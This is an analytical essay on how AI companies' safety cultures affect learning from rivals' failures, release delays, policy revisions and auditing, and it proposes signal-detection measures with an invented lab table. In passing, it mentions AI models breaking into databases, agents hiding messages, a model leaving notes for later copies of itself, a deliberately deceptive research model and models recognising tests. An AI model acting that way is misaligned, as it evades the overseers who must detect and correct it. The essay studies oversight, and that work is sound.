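A failure disclosed by a rival is also a safety signal, and researchers have studied how companies in other industries respond to such signals. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 to find out when a railroad benefits from its own experience of accidents and when it benefits from that of other railroads.

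Dahlin and Baum's answer depends on the railroad's aspiration level, which is roughly the accident rate its managers consider acceptable. Suppose the managers aim for four accidents per million miles. If the rate is 4.1, they will probably assume that their methods work and make small adjustments. If it is seven, they have a reason to find out what other railroads do differently. Consistent with this, Dahlin and Baum found that when a railroad's accident rate moved away from its aspiration level, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads.

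This suggests that an AI company is most likely to ignore a rival's failure when its own record looks about as good as it expected. A strong safety culture could help by setting a demanding target, so that even one serious incident seems far from acceptable. But managers can compare their target only with the incidents they know about. Anthropic's record looked better than it was until July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own files.

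*My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, lists four ways an organisation can learn from failures: analysing its own accidents, copying how others responded to theirs, adopting the recommendations of outside investigators, or following new rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. The chapter's subtitle stresses the importance of third parties in learning from others. AI companies have few of these, and METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate the break-ins. If AI companies learn slowly from each other, the lack of independent investigators may explain this as much as their cultures do.

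Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. These organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and knowledge from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and on their previous experience.

The space shuttle's history suggests that organisations may respond to a large threat but not to a small sign of one. In October 2002, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis dented one of its boosters. The crew came home safely, and NASA kept flying shuttles until foam destroyed Columbia three months later. By analogy, an AI company would probably respond to a rival's attack on a real business but ignore a report that the rival's model had written some odd notes.

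These main results are about failure in general, so they apply to rivals' failures only by inference. Rocket launches are also an unusually favourable setting for learning. Their failures are high-profile and hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out, whereas an AI model can break into a company's database without anyone noticing for months. Neither pair of researchers set out to compare strong safety cultures with weak ones, so their results can't show whether a strong one makes an organisation better at learning from rivals.

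### Google before ChatGPT

Google's slowness with chatbots in 2022 is weaker evidence that caution makes a company fall behind than it first appears. Google could hardly have missed the advance, because its own researchers had produced much of it. They invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. In 2021 the company announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but kept it mostly to itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022.

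According to a CNBC report that December, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. People relied on Google for accurate information, and language models often made things up.

Google also had a financial reason to wait. Search advertising brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it costs more to run. Google might therefore have held LaMDA back even without concerns about accuracy.

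Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in March 2023. An advertisement for Bard included a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's worry about its reputation was evidently reasonable, but it had not stopped the company from hurrying.

The threat to search revenue explains more of Google's behaviour than concern for reputation does. Waiting protected the search business until ChatGPT came out, and then exposed it to competition. Concern for reputation explains why Google delayed but not why it suddenly hurried, unless ChatGPT had also made the public more forgiving of chatbots' mistakes, which is possible.

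Google chose to wait, then launched within months of a rival's move, so a lack of technology was not the main obstacle. Protecting a reputation for accuracy is also a much narrower aim than preventing harm in general, so the case is little evidence about safety cultures. The delay did not shut Google out for good. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as three companies whose paid models have taken turns in the lead.

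### The first Claude

Anthropic had a stronger case that it waited for safety reasons. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 it said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it released it later because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It has also said it wanted to avoid setting off a race between AI companies.

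ChatGPT set off that race anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, but only to users it had approved. According to Vox, the general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July, more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Amodei has since said that the delay probably kept the company from leading in consumer AI.

We can't check that estimate, because nobody knows how many people would have used Claude if it had come first. Anthropic was a small company in 2022 and might have struggled to serve millions of users, and ChatGPT might have overtaken Claude within weeks. But Anthropic plausibly lost a great deal by being cautious. Its mistake, if it made one, was to underestimate how soon a rival would release something comparable. No rival had done so when Anthropic made its decision, so it hadn't missed what a rival was doing.

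### Dropping the promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. According to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The company dropped this pledge in February 2026.

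Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The revised policy separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from the safeguards it plans to adopt itself. One executive told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed politics, writing in a blog post quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, while safety had made little progress at the federal level.

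According to the argument from competition, if five companies are each a year away from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and the most careful one stops, the other four will still build theirs on schedule. The public will face the danger at about the same time, and the company that stopped won't be able to study such models directly or show the others how to make them safer.

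There are two good objections to this argument. One is that if four companies have a dangerous model instead of five, thieves and careless employees have fewer chances to misuse one, and a pause by a respected company might persuade a government to act. The more worrying one is that each of the five can use the same argument, so they would all carry on even if every one of them would prefer that everyone stopped. In a June 2026 post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said that having the option to slow or pause frontier development would be good for the world.

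People disagree about whether the revision was a sensible response to evidence or a concession to competitors. Anthropic had some evidence that one company's restraint doesn't hold others back, since it kept Claude private in 2022 and the race started anyway. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That person had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a panicked reaction to one rival's launch. The revision also introduced Risk Reports and a move towards outside review. Outsiders learned that Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for eleven months because the company disclosed it in a Risk Report.

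The other reading fits the pause pledge itself better. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge mainly because of competitors' progress and the political mood in Washington. Neither is evidence that its models had become less dangerous or its safeguards more reliable. Under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, loosening rules because of what rivals do is a sign of normalisation rather than learning. A promise to pause is also most valuable when it is hardest to keep, which is when rivals are close behind or ahead.

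Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. But the person who led the rewrite concedes that many people had come to see it as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had earlier warned that people were reading too much into the sentence about pausing.

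Whichever reading is right, Anthropic rewrote its best-known safety promise because rivals were advancing, so it had clearly noticed them. This counts against the idea that a safety ethos made the company oblivious to competition. It fits the third view's prediction that caution gives way when a rival moves, although Anthropic still showed some caution of other kinds.

### Safety "from second place"

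Commenting on a voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin listed the remark among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic really stands for. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that this and two other items on the list could have been handled better, but defended the strategy behind it.

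Anthropic tries to show that a company can build powerful AI responsibly, in the hope that others will copy it or that customers and governments will expect them to. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and has argued that it works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. Anthropic has also long wanted to build advanced models so that it can do safety research on them. In 2023, for example, its researchers made a deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training would remove the deception.

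These are good arguments for staying near the front, but they don't show that a company has to be first. A company two months behind the leader still has a very capable model to study, and its customers and regulators will still listen to it. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do useful safety work without selling a model. It would also be odd for a company to believe that only the leader can do safety work while hoping that others will follow its example.

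Staff who believe that safety depends on their company leading the field will treat a rival's better model as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, so a strong safety culture could make the company respond to rivals faster. It could also make almost any speed-up seem responsible, including one that leaves less time to check for unfamiliar hazards.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic held back a product in 2026, when it believed it was ahead. By Amodei's account, the company first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it offered the models to a limited set of partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational to simply release the model to everyone". He thought the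 company had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

Models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited by TechCentral.ie. A company that waits four months to release a model could therefore find that it is barely better than one customers can run themselves.

This is Anthropic's own account of what it gave up, and the company may have had other motives. Large models are expensive to run, and AI companies were competing hard for computing power, so Anthropic might have struggled to offer Mythos widely in February even if it had wanted to.

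The delay still ended differently from the earlier ones. Google and Anthropic launched their first chatbots after rivals had released theirs, whereas Anthropic says it released Mythos-class models when the safeguards were ready. If so, its caution was well calibrated. But Anthropic had used up much of its lead by June, so rivals were presumably closer, and the company might have released the models then anyway.

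Anthropic's revenue grew quickly over the same period. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The quarterly figures below combine the third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz cites with the growth rates in TechCentral.ie. The first two are calculations, and they add up to the half-year total.

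| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | – |
| April to June | about $11.6 billion | 145% |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the quarter when most customers couldn't use its best models, and growth slowed in the quarter after they could. Any serious damage to the business from holding back Mythos is hard to see in these figures.

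Caution might still have contributed to the slower third quarter. The features delayed by the spring pause would have arrived in the summer, so customers might not have noticed the pause until then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz offers other explanations. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and some people thought demand was seasonally weak. He also mentions a problem with how one Anthropic model retained customers' data.

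Whatever caused the weak quarter, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before it ended, and by late October Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available. Anthropic recovered quickly, although its critics expect caution to make it slow.

### Why one successful company doesn't settle it

Anthropic's growth shows that a company can hold back a model for safety reasons and still prosper. But caution may still have slowed its growth, which came while most of the industry was growing quickly. OpenAI, whose former employees complain that it moves too fast, was also one of the leaders.

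People discuss Anthropic partly because it succeeded. If another careful AI start-up had waited too long in 2022 and run out of money, few people would use it as an example. A fair comparison would include every AI company that began with similar resources, including those that failed, but nobody has ranked those companies by the strength of their safety cultures. The best available comparison across many firms is Sørensen's, which found that firms with strong cultures lost their advantage in volatile industries but didn't do worse than other firms.

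Safety may also help Anthropic sell its models. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, a bank choosing a model to handle its customers' accounts would prefer the careful company, and Anthropic's growth would be partly due to its caution. Caution might not help a company sell to teenagers, and customers might not reward precautions they never see. Businesses will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for research into whether a much later model might deceive its makers.

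Success can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. A company with the best model can delay its release for four months and still be competitive, whereas a company in fifth place might lose its investors. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos could therefore be a result of its lead. If so, it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave without one.

### What the mission costs, according to the prospectus

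Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it had to explain to investors how its mission could cost them money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

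Anthropic, quoted by TechCentral.ie, admits that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them. This concerns how quickly it builds better models, which is different from how quickly it notices what rivals have built.

Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the US military could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, and could harm its reputation however the court case ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

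Anthropic put no figure on its safety spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company described the work in an earlier draft as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. In a separate September post, it said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, moving all of it to other research would have given that research only about 6% more computing power. Safety work also takes up skilled researchers' time and delays launches, which may well slow the company more than the lost computing power does.

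A delay would be expensive because Anthropic depends on new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in the draft the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could have survived a delay of a few months.

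A prospectus is an awkward source for this question. Lawyers list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over an omission, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic expects large losses from its safety work. A company selling shares also doesn't want to sound eager to give up profits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, it doesn't plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. In his reading, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself.

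Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion. Legal experts told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that the demands of being a public company might affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Ordinary shareholders can't force a launch by voting, because the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust appoints a majority of the board and is supposed to protect the company's mission. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School pointed out that the founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more testing.

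Employees would have a financial reason to avoid a delay. NPR reports that their combined stake is worth an estimated $232 billion, so if a delay cut the share price by 5%, they would lose almost $12 billion on paper.

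## Signs that separate rigidity from well-calibrated caution

When an AI company delays a model because of an odd test result, outsiders can't easily tell whether its staff judged the danger well or followed a habit, since careful and rigid companies both delay models and call it caution. But staff at a careful company are better at telling dangerous observations from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how well people and machines pick out a signal from noise, measures that ability separately from willingness to raise the alarm.

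### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose staff at an AI company notice 1,000 oddities in a year, and ten of them are signs of a real hazard. The hit rate, H, is the share of those ten for which staff raise the alarm. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other 990, all harmless, for which they do. Neither rate means much alone, because staff who raised the alarm every time would have a perfect hit rate even if they couldn't tell a hazard from a bug.

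The theory assumes that each observation makes staff suspicious to some degree. Their suspicion of harmless oddities follows a bell curve, and their suspicion of real hazards follows a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. They raise the alarm whenever their suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe their performance:

- **Sensitivity** is d′ = z(H) − z(F). It measures the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, staff are guessing.
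- **The criterion** is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the peaks. If it is negative, staff raise the alarm readily. If it is positive, they need a lot of convincing.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Staff who catch 84% of hazards and flag 16% of harmless oddities have a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of about 0.

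Caution leads staff to raise alarms on weaker evidence, so they catch more hazards but also waste more time on false alarms. Rigidity makes staff worse at telling unfamiliar hazards from harmless events, and raising more alarms does little to fix that.

Companies with strong safety cultures should have low sensitivity to unfamiliar hazards if shared safety beliefs narrow attention, but their sensitivity should stay high if the right culture sharpens it. Commercial pressure would mostly raise the criterion for both familiar and unfamiliar hazards, because any alarm threatens the schedule. It can also lead managers to overrule alarms that staff have already raised, but the model doesn't cover that step.

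### Three invented labs

The labs in this table are imaginary, and so are their hit and false-alarm rates.

| Lab and type of hazard | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, familiar | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Birch, familiar | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Ash, novel | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Birch, novel | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Cedar, novel | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

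Ash and Birch are equally good at catching familiar hazards, but Birch is close to guessing about novel ones. This gap could be easy to miss in their overall records. If 95 of every 100 hazards are familiar, Ash will catch about 95 of the 100 and Birch about 92. Birch will also raise slightly fewer false alarms, so a board that saw only the totals might think Birch was the better-run lab.

Suppose Birch's managers discover the problem and tell staff to speak up more often. With a sensitivity of 0.27, staff would have to flag 84% of harmless oddities to catch 90% of novel hazards. Ash catches as many while flagging only 40%. Birch needs to get better at recognising unfamiliar danger, perhaps by hiring people who have seen other kinds of failure.

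Cedar tells novel hazards from harmless observations about as well as Ash does, although a critic might call it careless because it catches fewer hazards. Of 1,000 unfamiliar observations that include ten real hazards, Ash would catch nine and raise 396 false alarms, while Cedar would catch seven and raise about 149. Ash has the better threshold if missing one hazard does more harm than about 124 false alarms. That seems likely if a false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon and a miss lets a model attack a hospital. If each false alarm delayed a useful medical product by a week, Cedar's threshold might be better.

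The right level of caution therefore depends on how much harm missed hazards and false alarms do, so Ash and Cedar could both be well calibrated if those harms differ between them. Birch would catch four of the hazards and raise 297 false alarms, so it does worse than Cedar however harmful each kind of error is.

### Eight signs to look for

Any AI company would find it hard to calculate its sensitivity to new hazards, but its records should contain clues. The table lists what an investigator might expect to find.

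| Sign | At a rigid company | At a company with well-calibrated caution |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first observation to escalation | Short for named threats, long for anything else | Short for serious problems of either kind |
| Share of incidents that outsiders find | Stays high | Falls, even though outsiders keep looking |
| Threats added to and retired from the register | Additions follow accidents, and nothing ever leaves | Some additions come before any harm, and retirements have reasons |
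| Audits of dismissed warnings | Auditors find real problems, mostly of unfamiliar kinds | Auditors find few real problems |
| Dissenters' objections | Nobody answers them, and the same ones return | Somebody answers them, and the good ones change decisions |
| Time to check itself after a rival's failure | Short only if the failure is familiar | Short for unfamiliar failures too |
| Accuracy of recorded risk forecasts | The same kind of surprise keeps happening | Events happen about as often as staff predicted |
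| Changes to rules | Rules stay put, or move only one way | Rules tighten and loosen, on evidence that staff have written down |

Companies can improve most of these figures without getting better at noticing danger, usually by moving the threshold or changing what they count. So an investigator would learn more from several signs together than from any single one.

### How staff handle warnings

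To measure the time to escalation, an investigator needs two dates, which should be in the company's logs and messages. The first should be the date when somebody first records the odd behaviour, not when somebody first calls it a problem. For the messages between OpenAI's agents, that would be late May 2026 at the latest. A company could make its average time look excellent by choosing a later starting date or by telling staff to escalate everything the same day. Escalating everything would also send senior staff so many trivial reports that they would miss the warnings that mattered.

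An audit of dismissed warnings could reveal real problems that staff had missed. Auditors would draw a random sample of dismissed warnings, mix in some that staff had taken seriously, and judge each one afresh without knowing which were which. If they sampled 200 of 2,000 dismissed warnings and found two real problems, they would estimate about 20 in all. With a sample that small, though, the true number could be anywhere from two or three to about 70.

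The auditors should come from outside the company, since colleagues with the same beliefs would probably dismiss the same warnings. The company could also improve its audit results by making its automated monitors less sensitive, which would leave staff with fewer warnings to dismiss. Auditors would therefore need to know how many warnings the monitors produce and how often someone has changed the monitors' sensitivity.

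Objections are harder to count. Most of the public evidence comes from people who resigned, such as David Robinson and Mrinank Sharma, and the people who stayed may have had different experiences. A company's internal records of written objections, the replies to them and what happened afterwards would be better evidence.

An investigator should check whether the objections that managers accepted turned out to be right more often than the ones they rejected. A company shouldn't necessarily accept most objections. If one in ten is right, managers who accept them all show no more judgment than managers who reject them all. Managers could still make themselves look open-minded by inviting and accepting minor objections, and the comparison would leave out anyone who was too afraid to object.

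### What outsiders reveal

The share of incidents that outsiders find depends on how one counts. Anthropic's staff found all four of their company's break-ins, though outsiders had prompted them to look. One investigator might credit outsiders with none of these discoveries, while another might credit them with all four. Recording who prompted each search, as well as who ran it, would avoid this problem.

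A company can most easily get a good score by keeping outsiders away from its records. One that lets evaluators read millions of transcripts will probably have a larger share of its failures found by outsiders than one that lets them read none. The share is therefore useful only alongside a description of how much access the outsiders had, and it is most informative at a company where that access stays the same from year to year.

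Response times after a rival's failure are better for comparing companies, because every company learns of a public disclosure at about the same time. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and an investigator could ask each of their competitors when it began. The investigator would also need to ask what each company searched, because a company could run a superficial search the same day and report finding nothing, and even Anthropic's genuine first search missed the January attack.

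The sign of rigidity to look for is a slower response to unfamiliar failures than to familiar ones. One quick response doesn't rule rigidity out, because that failure may have been familiar. If a company usually checks itself within three days when a rival's model leaks dangerous biological information, but takes two months when a rival's model starts hiding messages, its staff probably depend too much on their list of known threats.

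### Lists, rules and forecasts

A threat register is a list of hazards that an organisation has agreed to watch for, like the one in an AI company's safety policy. The number of additions per year could rise because staff are thinking ahead or because they keep having accidents, so comparing the date of each addition with the date of the first known harm is more useful. In Turner's sequence, organisations mostly revise their lists after disasters, so additions that come before any harm are a good sign.

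Investigators should check whether each new entry in the threat register led anyone to build a test or change a procedure, because staff can pad the register by splitting "cyberattacks" into six entries. They should also check whether the company retires old threats, because a list that only grows will eventually take up all the time staff could have spent looking for new ones. But a company might also retire a threat because the precautions were expensive, so it should explain why the threat no longer needs watching.

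Companies publish dated versions of their safety policies, so the public can already check how their rules change. Barkett and colleagues' test compares those dates with rivals' moves and new evidence. It works best if the company has said in advance what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise, the company can decide to loosen a rule and look for a reason afterwards. It could also loosen one rule a lot to keep to its schedule, make five small improvements to its paperwork, and then claim that its rules get both stricter and looser.

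In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration both loosened and tightened its rules on coronavirus antibody tests. It tightened them in response to evidence that many tests were unreliable.

Recorded forecasts are the most direct test of calibration. Suppose that before each of 50 launches, staff write down a 2% chance of a serious incident. If one launch goes wrong, their forecasts look about right, but if five do, staff were too confident. If the launches that went wrong all involved hazards missing from the register, staff underestimated the risk from hazards they hadn't thought of.

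Outsiders can't score the ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports this way, because Anthropic has rated risks as "very low" or "low", and nobody can say how many incidents would make "very low" wrong. Percentages would help, but a company could still get a good average by recording hundreds of safe predictions about threats it understands well. Birch looked good for the same reason, so investigators should score forecasts about unfamiliar hazards separately.

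### Why a good survey score proves little

The most common way to assess a safety culture is to give staff a questionnaire. *Assessing the statistical properties and underlying model structure of fifteen safety constructs* (van Kampen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of Dutch safety professionals in which over 60% of organisations measured safety culture or staff perceptions of safety. Questionnaires are cheap, and managers can compare the results from year to year, but the results are weak evidence of how staff will respond to a new hazard.

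The best-known example comes from Snorre A, an oil and gas platform off Norway. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared a 2003 survey of safety culture on the platform with two investigations of a gas blowout there on 28 November 2004. Le Coze's account puts the blowout within weeks or months of the survey, and the dates show a gap of at least ten months.

Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes how the crew were pulling tubing out of a damaged well so they could drill a new branch from it. The movement sucked up gas, which escaped through the seabed until the sea under the platform seemed to boil. Helicopters took most of the 216 people off, and 35 stayed to fight the blowout. To run the pumps, they had to restart the main generators, which could have ignited the gas. They stopped the flow the next morning, when they had almost run out of the heavy mud they were pumping into the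 well. Nobody died, and Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority credited chance and favourable circumstances.

The authority's investigators found 28 breaches of the regulations, 21 in planning on land and seven on the platform. Statoil, now called Equinor, ran the platform's field and carried out its own analysis with university researchers. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that this analysis found, among other things, that people had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

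The earlier survey had given a much better impression. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, by Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), reports that Antonsen found an inverse relationship between the survey results and the investigators' findings. The culture could have deteriorated in the meantime, although cultures usually change slowly. The survey may also have been accurate about the people who answered it but missed problems elsewhere, since it was about the platform and three-quarters of the breaches happened in planning on land.

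Boskeljon-Horst and her colleagues made a similar comparison at a helicopter squadron in the Royal Netherlands Air Force. In September 2013, 31 of its 76 pilots and crew completed a questionnaire on 28 topics. For each topic, they chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace, without knowing which the researchers considered most mature. They mostly described a squadron that was open, learned from past incidents and balanced safety against the mission. The next month, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

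The investigators' account was less flattering. The co-pilot had noticed the post but decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away, and a similar accident had happened in the squadron three years earlier. The crew had also rejected their assigned parking spot as unsafe and chosen another. In the questionnaire, such independence counted as a sign of a mature culture, but Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues took the investigators to mean that too much of it had led to the accident.

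They conclude that the questionnaire inversely predicted the outcome, which is a strong claim to base on one accident. They also decided themselves which of the investigators' findings matched which survey topics, and someone else might have matched them differently. Both comparisons were possible only because an accident followed a survey.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, support surveys more strongly. Van Kampen and colleagues describe one of 28 studies and another of 24 that both found a small relationship between safety climate and accidents or injuries, and a third that found a modest one. The researcher Dov Zohar considered such results a robust basis for prediction across industries and countries. But much of this research concerns injuries to individual workers, which were also the wrong measure to rely on at Texas City.

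Surveys probably measure the criterion better than they measure sensitivity. A refinery worker can honestly answer that she would stop work if something looked unsafe, but it might never occur to her that a contractor's laptop was unsafe. She can't report that blind spot because she doesn't know she has it.

Managers also have to decide what counts as a good result. In September 2005, two months before releasing its analysis of the blowout, Statoil announced the results of a staff survey. According to Equinor (2005), most employees weren't afraid to speak out if a colleague took chances, but about a third feared a negative response. The manager of the company's safety programme found most of the results gratifying. But with a third of employees fearing a negative response, whether anyone gave a warning could depend on who saw the problem.

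Investigations are also an imperfect standard, because investigators know the outcome and can stop too soon. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, warn that blaming a poor culture can end the search for causes early. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) interpreted Snorre A differently in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*. They blamed a culture of optimising business performance and credited the crew's imagination with saving the platform. The chief safety delegate, whom Lindberg quotes, said that Snorre A had been driven very hard with too little maintenance. That reading fits the view that commercial pressure is the main weakness.

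Interviews can correct some of a survey's mistakes. When consultants assessed Norway's rail administration in 2010, their questionnaire and interviews produced different results. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, concluded that questionnaires alone weren't enough. His firm carried out such assessments, so it had some interest in recommending the more elaborate kind, but the conclusion is reasonable. An interviewer can ask for examples, and someone who says that everyone speaks up may be unable to recall a recent one.

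### What auditors of AI companies would examine

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI employee who regretted spreading the idea of iterative deployment, has since co-written a detailed proposal for outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for independent experts with access to confidential information to examine whole companies, including their safety and security culture. They would assess culture periodically and in depth, because it changes slowly, and use continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as software settings.

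The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on a particular AI system and interview key staff about who reports to whom. The second takes months at least. Auditors read release checklists, escalation logs, records of decisions and information about past incidents. They also interview people from safety, security, policy and product teams to compare how the company makes decisions in practice with what its policies require. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third level, which takes years, and the fourth, which aims to detect deliberate deception, weren't yet feasible.

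The second level would give auditors much of what they need to check the eight signs, especially the escalation logs. It would also reach places that staff overlook. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors can approve a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal research model. An audit focused on the best-known product might miss places like Anthropic's contractor platforms and its outside firm's test range.

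But auditors could share the blind spots of the companies they audit. In this proposal, they would check companies against regulations, industry best practices and the companies' own safety policies. Brundage and colleagues say their four categories of risk largely match company policies, emerging industry standards, and laws and codes such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. That agreement makes an audit easier to run, but it also makes a hazard missing from one list more likely to be missing from all of them. A company could then pass every audit and still be as weak as Birch on novel hazards.

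Brundage and colleagues seem aware of the danger. They want auditors to choose their own measures, adjust the scope when problems appear, and avoid turning the audit into a "checkbox exercise". They also point out that it is easy to audit what is most visible instead of what is most risky. To avoid this, an auditor might start with the warnings that staff had filed under "other".

Some of the groundwork for the eight signs is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unresolved problems by stage of risk management, but leaves out monitoring, review, recording and reporting to keep the work manageable. Those activities would supply most of the data for the signs. Ziosi and colleagues may add them later. They also caution that a short list of problems in an area may mean that people understand it poorly, not that it is in good shape.

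### Hazards nobody has confirmed

The main obstacle to using any of these signs is that people can tell hits from misses only after somebody confirms the hazard. An investigator calculating Anthropic's hit rate in June 2026 wouldn't have counted the January attack as a miss, because nobody knew about it. A company can't record a miss it hasn't noticed, so the companies with the worst sensitivity may have the best figures.

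Successful alarms cause the opposite problem, because they can look like false ones. Suppose staff stop a training run because the model is leaving notes for later copies of itself, and they change the environment so that the model no longer does this. If nothing bad happens, they may have prevented a disaster or wasted a week on a harmless quirk. An investigator who counts it as a false alarm could be punishing staff for preventing harm.

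Novel hazards are also rare, and once a company has confirmed one, it is no longer novel. If Ash and Birch each faced only three novel hazards, Birch would catch at least as many as Ash about 15% of the time, even though Ash is more than twice as likely to catch each one. Investigators could wait for more cases, but by then the companies would have different staff and models.

A partial solution is for an outside team to hide harmless imitations of unfamiliar dangers in a company's training logs, along with meaningless oddities, and see which ones staff escalate. Because the team would know which were which, it could calculate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate within weeks. Staff might learn to recognise the imitations, though, just as AI models sometimes recognise tests, and the team could plant only dangers its members had thought of.
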